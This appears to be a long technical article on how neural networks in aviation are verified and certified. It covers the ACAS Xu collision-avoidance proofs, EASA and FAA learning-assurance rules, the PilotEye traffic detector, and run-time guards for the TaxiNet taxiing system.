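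A successful proof can also guarantee less safety than it seems to. The property for an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They close at over 1,900 feet per second, so at the same height they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 25 feet in that time. The proof rules out advice to carry on, but a system that first advised a turn at this point would satisfy the property without preventing the collision.

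### Aircraft and network together

Each of these properties concerns a single calculation by a single network, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of calculations, on how the aircraft responds, and on the advisory the next network then produces.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the complete loop is safe. They generously assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. That left a finite number of inputs, which they could check by running the networks. They worked backwards second by second from every possible near collision to see whether it could have begun with the intruder outside the system's range of ten nautical miles.

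Bak and Tran usually found such a path in less than a minute. When they replayed the encounters without rounding, the original networks failed too. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's track when the system turned it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction changed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean directly behind, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

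Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and tried again. The proof succeeded after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes, but they found another collision at 964 feet per second. The proof holds only for the version with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The networks would then behave like a very large table whose entries the computer calculates as needed.

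Random simulation would probably have missed the most surprising cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal height, no aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second had a near collision, but Bak and Tran found one at 882 feet per second.

Other researchers have proved the loop safe for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) studied simplified networks and relaxed the limits on acceleration and turn rate until the guarantee failed, which showed how much variation the system could tolerate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examined networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. For level flight, it proved safety after two kinds of previous advice, taking about 20 minutes for each. In a separate experiment with an airship, a controller that did very well on average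 was vulnerable to unlikely gusts of wind.

### Sensor error and rounding

Sensors are imperfect, so an aircraft's true position always differs slightly from the one its computer uses. Katz and colleagues addressed part of this problem by testing whether a small change in the inputs could alter the advice in five situations. In two of them, Reluplex found such a change within a certain distance of the original inputs and proved that there was none within half that distance. But five situations are a tiny part of the whole range. Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis that could account for sensor error, inexact turns and slow pilots throughout an encounter. It took 227 hours of processor time, even for a simplified horizontal system with the speeds of both aircraft fixed.

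Rounding causes a different problem. Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 0, because the computer has no room for the extra 1. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders. *TAO* (2025) warns that a proof about exact numbers can certify a network that fails on a real machine.

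Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time. It checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result. Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem because it runs the network itself, provided the aircraft performs the calculation the same way. Developers who follow DO-333, aviation's supplement on formal methods, are already expected to show that a proof applies to the program and the machine it runs on.

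### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Marabou succeeded Reluplex in 2019, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks, which often process images. The strongest current tools instead push ranges of values through the network layer by layer, as in the step above that limited y to 2, and split the problem where the resulting limits are too loose. Graphics processors can do this for many cases at once.

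The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. In the yearly competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks based on the original ten properties. Three tools completed all of them and agreed that 139 hold and 47 do not. In the same competition, seven tools solved every problem for a set of networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last.

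Proving properties of image networks is harder. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe has 138 million parameters, but the properties for it concern small changes to particular pictures. The best tool solved 38 of 60 problems chosen partly for their difficulty. One of the networks used in those problems classified 83.5 percent of its test pictures correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66 percent that the answer was correct and would stay the same after a barely visible change to the pixels. Even proofs for every test picture would cover only those pictures and slight variations of them, not the other images an aircraft's camera will capture.

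The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. An early prototype did so 955 times, and the fourth-placed tool did so 94 times. An aviation company that relied on such a tool would need evidence that it works. In the long term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Language models are much harder to verify. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on the behaviour of individual layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million trained numbers, but not of the whole model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers for large networks usually gain speed by leaving some questions undecided. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With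 a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts ten tokens long. A proof about so many texts is feasible only if the set has a compact mathematical description, and there is no useful one for "everything a user might type".

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about ordinary programs have mostly been expensive because experts had to write them, but AI is changing this. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark reports that AI systems writing code together with a proof of its correctness succeeded 27 percent of the time in the language Lean, 44 percent in Rust and 82 percent in Dafny. He expected the figures to rise quickly, and models have since become much better at mathematics.

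A failed attempt at a proof does little harm, because a proof checker rejects any proof with a gap. This removes the main objection to relying on a language model, which a lecture table in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) sums up as "makes stuff up". The checker accepts a valid proof no matter who or what wrote it, so engineers need to trust only the checker and the statement it has checked.

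AI reduces the work of verifying neural networks less directly, because much of that work is computation and AI does not make an NP-complete problem easy. But it can write better verifiers. Bak and a colleague had AI write the code for Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344 and gave no incorrect answers, while the winner gave one. AI could also do much of the mathematics that connects a network to the motion of an aircraft, which experts have had to work out for each system.

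As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Vojdani's table lists the weakness of formal verification as the high effort of describing the system and its requirements mathematically. AI can help with some of this too. *ConVer* (2026) has language models write contracts, which state what each part of a program may assume and must deliver. On 24 difficult programs, this raised the share that a verifier could handle from 42 to 62 percent, and the quality of the contracts was the limiting factor.

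These contracts help prove a requirement that somebody has already stated. A model can also suggest requirements, but a proof checker cannot determine whether they are the right ones, just as a proof could not have exposed the flaw in MCAS. The checker would accept a proof that a drone will be advised to turn less than a second before impact. Someone who understands the aircraft and its surroundings has to notice that this would not be enough to keep the drone safe.

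ACAS Xu makes that judgement unusually easy. Each network has only five inputs, all physical quantities. Simple equations describe how the aircraft move, there is an agreed definition of a near collision, and engineers can compare the networks' outputs with the original table. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI would need equally precise descriptions of much more complex environments.

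## Draft rules for machine learning in aircraft, and the PilotEye application

The engineers behind ACAS Xu could compare each network with the table it imitated. A camera system that looks for other aircraft has no such table, because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show an aircraft and which show a bird or a smudge on the lens. The Swiss company Daedalean developed one such system, PilotEye, with the American avionics maker Avidyne. The application for certification dates from December 2021, when neither Europe nor the United States had rules for machine learning in aircraft. Both were still working on them in the autumn of 2026.

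### Where the older standards stop working

SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning in aircraft in 2019. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, the older standards assume that engineers start from explicit requirements, that people design software other people can understand, and that source code traces back to a requested function. Machine learning undermines these assumptions because training produces the detailed design from data.

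Reviewers can trace a line of code to a requirement, but they cannot do the same for one of a network's million weights, or say whether the network would be safer without that weight. Coverage measures such as MC/DC also lose their value. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

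The older standards are still useful, but they provide no way to check the part of a network that comes from data. A network runs as software, so DO-178C applies to the program that does its arithmetic, and engineers can analyse hazards at the level of the aircraft much as before.

### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA calls the missing part learning assurance. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA's reasoning that assurance should shift to the data and the learning, and that the hardest task is to guarantee generalisation, which is good performance on data the model has never seen. Under EASA's definition, a company must do planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance.

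EASA and Daedalean worked out the steps of learning assurance in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021, the second of which used Daedalean's traffic detector as its example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting process as a W. Engineers usually draw the traditional process as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training. The steps below use a traffic detector as an example, with invented numbers.

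Engineers first state the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a system that detects other aircraft, this might include daylight, visibility above five kilometres, and traffic ranging from gliders to airliners. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each close one nautical mile in 15 seconds. If the pilot needs those 15 seconds to look, decide and turn, the system must find the other aircraft at least one nautical mile away. At that distance, if a camera spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels, a ten-metre wingspan is about 20 pixels wide and the fuselage is only two or three pixels high.

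The domain determines what data the team needs. The data should be complete, covering every part of the domain, and representative, resembling what the system will meet in use. Five kinds of weather, four of light, six of terrain, eight types of aircraft and six directions of approach make 5,760 combinations, even without counting distance. Someone also has to mark the aircraft in every picture, and if a labeller keeps missing distant gliders, the network will learn to miss them too.

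The team then splits the data into a training set, from which the network learns; a validation set, on which engineers compare candidate networks; and a test set, which they keep for the end. "Validation" here doesn't have the meaning it has in safety engineering. All pictures from one flight should go into the same set, because if frames of the same glider were in both the training and test sets, the network could pass the test by memorizing that glider.

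Before training starts, the team chooses its measure of performance, the network designs it will try and the rule for choosing among them. It keeps records that let an auditor trace each version of the model back to its data and settings. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers companies to rely on the training software as little as possible. A company that claims credit for the software has to qualify it, by the same logic that DO-330 applies to compilers and code generators.

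Next the team verifies the trained model on the test set and checks how well it performs under noise and other small disturbances. It also studies each failure individually and passes the failures to the safety engineers, because an average detection rate of 95 percent can hide the fact that, for example, most of the misses are white gliders in front of clouds. Proofs like those for ACAS Xu can also help, but they mostly cover small changes to particular pictures.

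During implementation, the team moves the network from the powerful computers used for training to a small computer in the aircraft, often rounding the network's numbers to save memory. Each conversion can change the output, so the team has to show that the network has kept its performance, and measure running time and memory use on the real hardware. Someone independent also checks that the developers used the data as planned and that the data still match the requirements.

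In service, a monitor should detect inputs unlike those the team prepared for, such as the view through a cracked lens. EASA also expects people to watch for gradual changes in the data and declining performance. A network that stays fixed in use cannot adapt to a new type of drone, so the manufacturer has to retrain it and gather much of the evidence again.

### How loose a generalisation bound can be

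EASA wants companies to state generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform in use than in development. A bound's usefulness depends mainly on whether the network was trained on the data.

Suppose engineers test a finished network on n independent pictures it has never seen. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

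With 10,000 pictures and 95 percent confidence, the added term is √(3.0 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. A network that got 2 percent of the test pictures wrong therefore has a true error rate below about 3.2 percent.

The training pictures cannot support the same calculation, because the training procedure chose the network for doing well on them. A bound based on them has to hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are M such networks, the formula becomes

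true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, so ln M is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training pictures, the added term is √(5,500,000 / 200,000), or about 5.3. The bound therefore limits the error rate to at most 530 percentage points above the training error, which is worthless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. To reduce the term to one percentage point, the team would need about 28 billion training pictures.

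Networks of this size still often generalise well, so the bound describes their performance poorly. It must hold for every possible set of weights, including ones that training would never reach. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but testing on new pictures usually gives a much more useful figure.

The test set loses some of this advantage if the team reuses it. If the team chooses the best of 1,000 networks by their test results, M in the formula becomes 1,000, and the added term for 10,000 pictures grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that developers must carefully control any use of the test set on several models.

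Both bounds also assume that the pictures in use come from the same source as the test pictures. If the team tested only over Switzerland, a bound of 3.2 percent is not guaranteed to hold over the Sahara.

### Why successive frames are not independent

A traffic detector looks at many pictures of the same aircraft, so occasional misses would matter little if they were independent. A detector that missed an approaching aircraft in 10 percent of frames would then miss it in ten frames in a row with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A mediocre network would appear to beat aviation's strictest limit within a second.

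But consecutive frames are almost the same picture. A network that cannot tell a grey aircraft from a grey hillside will probably fail again a tenth of a second later. The 10 percent miss rate might come from a network that misses every frame in 5 percent of encounters and about one frame in 19 in the rest. The chance of missing ten frames in a row is then about 5 percent, 500 million times higher than if the misses were independent. The elevator devices with two identical channels had the same problem with shared failures.

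Waiting for the picture to change helps the network least when an aircraft is on a collision course, because the aircraft stays at nearly the same place in the camera's view and only grows larger, slowly at first. An aircraft that will pass safely moves across the background, which gives the network new chances to detect it.

The dependence also weakens the test. If 10,000 test frames come from 100 encounters with 100 frames each, the team can safely count only 100 independent results. The added term in the first bound then rises from 1.2 to about 12 percentage points. Adding more frames from the same 100 encounters would not reduce it.

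Traffic detectors usually use a tracking filter, a program that joins detections from separate frames into a path. Standard filters assume that errors at different moments are independent, so they can greatly underestimate the uncertainty in the path. Cima and colleagues treat the combination of network and tracking as a separate topic in the safety assessment. A safety engineer needs to know the share of encounters in which the warning comes too late, and measuring it requires many different encounters.

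### EASA's levels and the link to the AI Act

EASA sorts AI systems by how much is left to people. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Role of the AI system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorting recorded sensor data |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Pointing out another aircraft to the pilot |
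| 2 | Decides or acts under a person's oversight | Turning away from traffic while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human involvement at the time | Flying a cargo drone that nobody is watching |

These levels are separate from the design assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be. A Level 1 system can be dangerous if its advice is wrong and the pilot has no way to tell.

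EASA has developed its guidance in concept papers. The 2021 paper covered Level 1, and in March 2024 EASA added Level 2 in a 283-page document that it described as usable but not yet definitive. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) published in June, adds Level 3, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. Reinforcement learning fits the steps above badly because there is no set of examples with correct answers to test against, and because the system's actions change the inputs it receives next.

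In November 2025, EASA published the proposal NPA 2025-07, its first step from non-binding concept papers towards binding rules. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which affects aircraft indirectly through Article 108. This article amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules for AI in safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. EASA wants the proposal to support AI in the domains that Article 108 identifies, and to make it easier to add other parts of aviation later.

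The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it leaves out advanced automation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal also allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA promised another proposal in 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each domain.

The public could comment on NPA 2025-07 until March 2026. Six months later, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), EASA had yet to respond to the comments or issue the follow-up proposal. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August, and its outcome was also still open in September. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements in NPA 2025-07 as independent of any technology. Companies will therefore need a more specific standard that explains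 how to meet them, as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

### The joint standard, ED-324

The joint committee is writing that standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. The standard treats the learned model and the processing of its data as one unit, called a "machine learning constituent". The usual hazard analysis comes before this unit, and DO-178C applies after it.

The first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples marked with the right answer, and the model must not change once it is in use. Companies cannot use the standard if the hazard analysis calls for a level above DAL C, which excludes anything whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B. EASA has set the same limit for the first applications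 it will accept. A company also cannot avoid a level by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that developers have shown that learned systems are compatible with conventional assurance up to DAL C in a few applications, including one that classifies runway signs. It also cites a literature review that concluded no single method is enough at every level.

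Work on the draft has been slow. SAE members voted on it until April 2025 and submitted about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In mid-2025 EUROCAE still aimed to publish the standard by the end of that year. The committee's August 2025 presentation gave June 2026 as the date, and the working group's current page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting material, example applications and a study of reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

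The delay matters in Europe because EASA wants to use the standard to support its new rules. EASA also wants the standard to draw on a wide range of real projects, but few of them have finished.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA began later and has not proposed comparable rules. According to a summary of its roadmap, FAA (2024), the agency intends to use existing regulation as much as possible, move in small steps and learn from experience. At first it will approve only learned systems, which stay fixed in use, and not learning systems, which keep changing. When an applicant proposes something the rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on a method in a document called an issue paper.

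Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, went through this process with a function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces a calculation that takes much more computation. The FAA and Collins rated the function DAL D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules.

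Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, take this to show that existing processes can handle neural networks. It is a fairly easy case because this network, like the ACAS Xu networks, imitates an algorithm, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any input. For PilotEye, somebody has to mark the aircraft in each picture to supply the right answer.

The FAA has also told companies which properties of a trained model it wants them to specify and measure:

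- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- the expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Much of this overlaps with EASA's list, but the emphasis is on the finished model. The FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it concentrates on how developers work and says too little about evaluating the model installed in the aircraft.

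The FAA's research suggests more specific rules than its strategy does. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026 after a project that ended in 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which another component monitors the learned one. The FAA also sponsored work by Paul, Prince and colleagues, who used the three overarching properties of intent, correctness and innocuity to build a safety argument for a learned system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. Their report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), is aimed at the highest assurance level, which ED-324 excludes. The runway system is an example for developing the method, so the work does not show that the FAA would approve such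 a product.

Without a shared standard, a company may have to prove the same system safe twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear this could make machine learning too expensive for many uses. The two authorities already have an agreement to recognise each other's findings, which could reduce the duplication if they accept similar evidence.

### PilotEye

PilotEye uses a camera on the aircraft to detect other traffic and warn the pilot. Other traffic systems rely on the positions that many aircraft broadcast by radio, so they cannot detect birds, parachutes, or gliders without transmitters. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, describes the system as an addition to existing equipment for fixed-wing aircraft. Daedalean trains PilotEye's neural network on recordings from flights over different regions and then freezes it, so the same input always gives the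 same output.

*Behind the Scenes*, which Daedalean wrote and Future Transport-News published, puts PilotEye at DAL C, the level for failures with major effects. That is plausible because PilotEye only adds to what the pilot can see, so an attentive pilot is no worse off if it misses a glider. Daedalean used the ordinary standards for the system, hardware and software, and wants to certify later products at higher levels. It argues that moving from DAL C to DAL A takes more verification but not a different implementation. This is roughly right for ordinary code, but the committee could not agree on the additional verification a learned model would need.

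In April 2022, four months after the application, EASA published a special condition, a rule for cases that the normal requirements don't cover. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) states that an unnamed company in a recent certification project had proposed using a neural network in its system. The condition requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the 2021 concept paper, which made that paper's guidance mandatory for the project.

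Daedalean had helped EASA develop the ideas behind that paper in joint projects. EASA needed a partner with a real system, because much of the method would probably have remained vague without one. But a company that helps to write a method is likely to favour evidence it can produce. The FAA's parallel review is a useful check because the FAA did not take part in those projects.

Performance is harder to judge from outside, because AOPA's article gives no detection rate, warning distance or count of false alarms. A buyer would want all three, measured per encounter and separately for different weather and backgrounds. AOPA does report that the network can recognise objects from a few pixels and tolerates some dirt, fog and rain, but does worse as visibility falls. Daedalean is working on infrared cameras to help with this.

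By October 2025, nearly four years after the application, PilotEye had passed two of the four audits that regulators use to follow a software project, and the third had begun that summer. The first two audits usually cover planning and development, and the third covers verification, so the hardest questions about the network remained. AOPA wrote at the time that no authority had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine learning by the end of 2025, but news of a certificate for PilotEye is hard to find.

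In August 2025, the European drone maker Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million and planned to concentrate on uncrewed aircraft, according to AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Buys Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Daedalean* (2025). When the purchase closed in December, ASDNews (2025) reported that civil work would continue while military uses would speed up. A slow civil certification may now have to compete with military projects for the same engineers.

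### Whether DO-178C's record carries over

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe learning assurance as essentially equivalent to traditional development assurance, but adapted to data. On this view, regulators are extending a method with a good safety record. Hazard analysis, independent checks, version control and the rules for ordinary code remain, and the new steps fill a gap between them.

Nobody knows which parts of DO-178C, if any, produced that safety record. Perhaps much of it came from people reading and understanding the code. If so, learning assurance keeps the paperwork but loses that human review, because nobody can read a million weights in the same way. The FAA has a related objection to ED-324, which is that a company may manage its data perfectly and still end up with a bad network.

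Learning assurance has one advantage over DO-178C, which is that it requires developers to measure how often the finished model is wrong on data not used to train it. This is direct evidence about the product, whereas DO-178C deliberately gives software no failure rate. The new rules therefore depart from DO-178C more than their supporters suggest, and some of what they add answers the objection.

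This evidence is useful only for modest targets, which is a good reason for stopping at DAL C. The limit for major failures is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which formally does not apply to design mistakes but gives an idea of scale. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would complete in a year. For hazardous failures, where the limit is 10⁻⁷, completing the test in a year would take 10,000 aircraft. Even the smaller trial would be large for PilotEye, since private aircraft fly far fewer hours.

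A measured error rate also cannot show that the requirement was right. According to the committee's presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is true only if the thresholds are right, and the right thresholds for a traffic detector depend on what pilots do once they have the detector.

Suppose a pilot alone spots 60 percent of conflicting aircraft in time, the detector finds 90 percent, and their misses are independent. Together they find 96 percent. If the pilot comes to trust the detector and looks outside less, spotting only 20 percent, the total falls to 92 percent, which is still much better than the 60 percent without a detector. In haze, the detector might find only 30 percent. The total would then be 72 percent with a pilot who still spots 60 percent, but 44 percent with one who spots only 20 percent, which is worse than an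 attentive pilot with no detector.

The network could meet its clear-weather requirement throughout. To discover the problem, somebody would have to study ordinary pilots after they had used the system for months, much as Boeing would have had to study ordinary crews facing a failed sensor. The first issue of ED-324 leaves out human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report. EASA includes them in its framework and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

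## Machine learning behind an independent guard: a taxiing aircraft and elevator dispatching

PilotEye relies on a pilot to catch what the network misses, and a pilot's attention can fade with habit. When a few measurable limits separate safe from unsafe operation, engineers can automate this check. A learned component controls the system, a guard monitors the limits, and a simple fallback takes over when the system is about to break one. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance.

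The guard does not depend on how the network works. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that a more complex main controller does not make the guard harder to verify, and that engineers can change the controller without verifying the guard again. The second advantage matters for machine learning because retraining ACAS Xu's networks would have invalidated every proof about them.

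A guard can often rely on rough external measurements. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to checking an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Operators can protect a reactor core using a few readings of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity.

### When the guard has to act

A system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The guard therefore has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover the system.

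For a taxiing aircraft whose fallback is to brake, the distance needed to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the time before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. The table uses invented values of 0.5 seconds and 2 metres per second squared, and assumes that the aircraft keeps rolling straight ahead at an angle to the centreline.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Sideways movement at 5° | Sideways movement at 20° |
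|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 2.6 m | 10.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 8.75 m | 0.8 m | 3.0 m |

Suppose the aircraft can stray 8 metres from the centreline before a wheel leaves the pavement, and the guard's position estimate may be wrong by 1 metre. At 10 m/s and 5 degrees, the guard has to brake before the estimated deviation exceeds 8 − 1 − 2.6 = 4.4 metres. At 20 degrees and the same speed, braking fails even if the aircraft is on the centreline when braking starts. The guard therefore has to limit the combination of speed and angle as well as the deviation.

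The calculation holds only if its assumptions are correct. If a wet surface halves the deceleration, the aircraft needs 55 metres to stop, and the limit falls from 4.4 metres to 2.2. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model.

### TaxiNet without a guard

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. Boeing developed it for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A handwritten program then uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

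In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the taxiing system in a flight simulator, without a guard. In more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds, they varied the time of day, the clouds and the rain, and started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. To succeed, the aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and then stay there. It succeeded in 55.2 percent of runs and left the runway in 9.1 percent.

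The failures had ordinary causes. The network estimated the aircraft's position poorly in dim morning light, and also on clear afternoons because the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture. Where a second runway crossed the first, the markings disappeared and the aircraft veered off. When the researchers gave the steering program the true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed every case that had failed, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

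Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83 percent and cut departures from the runway to 0.6 percent, although the network still could not handle the intersection. In 30-second runs with deliberately difficult starting conditions, 0.6 percent amounts to about 0.7 departures per hour. If leaving the runway counted as a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour, a guard could miss at most about one departure in 72,000. It would then have to meet SIL 4, which ISO considers too difficult for elevators. The network's quality therefore still matters when there is a guard, and Hobbs and colleagues also say that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

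### Four monitors and three commands

Collins Aerospace built a guard for Boeing's taxiing system in the same DARPA programme. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors. The first three estimate the aircraft's position by conventional methods that engineers can verify.

| Monitor | What it does | When the guard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Tracks the sideways position from GPS velocity | First choice |
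| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by looking for edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or less accurate, and to correct the GPS position |
| Inertial | Tracks the position from measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow a return to normal after an intervention |

One program selects the position estimate with the highest confidence. Another predicts where the aircraft would stop and issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Collins generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

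Stopping is not entirely safe, because an aircraft standing on a runway is in the way of the next one. Collins therefore also required the guard to avoid unnecessary stops, which is why it has a slow command. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, from 30 metres to less than 9 in the table above, and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates.

To test the guard, the engineers used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Both times the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These tests make it credible that a guard can contain a bad network, but so few runs provide almost no evidence about whether it would miss one departure in 72,000.

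The monitors are also not fully independent of the network. The vision monitor uses camera images too, so low sun could blind both. Low sun does not affect GPS or inertial sensing, but inertial errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of half a metre after ten seconds and 4.5 metres after thirty, so the inertial monitor can only fill in briefly when other sensors are unavailable.

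More generally, Cofer questions whether engineers can always build monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because GPS measures the aircraft's position without using pictures. Without GPS, a guard would soon have to find the centreline in pictures, the task that led Boeing to use a network.

### Guards that use the network's own estimates

Later research has studied guards without an independent view of the aircraft's position. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the taxiing problem to study a guard that restricts the available actions to account for errors in the network's estimates. *GUARDIAN* (2026) considers an attacker who slightly alters the network's input. In its simulation, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s without a filter could break its safety limits under such an attack.

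A network's own uncertainty estimates do not solve the problem. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that these estimates will be inaccurate outside normal conditions, so the aircraft could be "confidently misguided". The paper adapts a check from satellite navigation, in which a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs tests whether all the measured distances fit a single position. The adapted check can expose one bad measurement, but it works less well if fog shifts all the measurements consistently.

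Boeing has since moved to a real aircraft, and in 2025 it tested automatic taxiing on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California. Engineers in a trailer sent the taxi instructions digitally. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the system uses machine learning and that the tests were part of a joint project with EASA on regulatory requirements for such AI. Boeing (2025) says the aim is safety, since ground operations account for more than 10 percent of deaths on commercial airplanes. It expects pilots to monitor the system constantly, as they do an autopilot, which again raises the problem of fading attention.

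### A guard with a record in service

The F-16 fighter has carried a guard since late 2014, though it monitors a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

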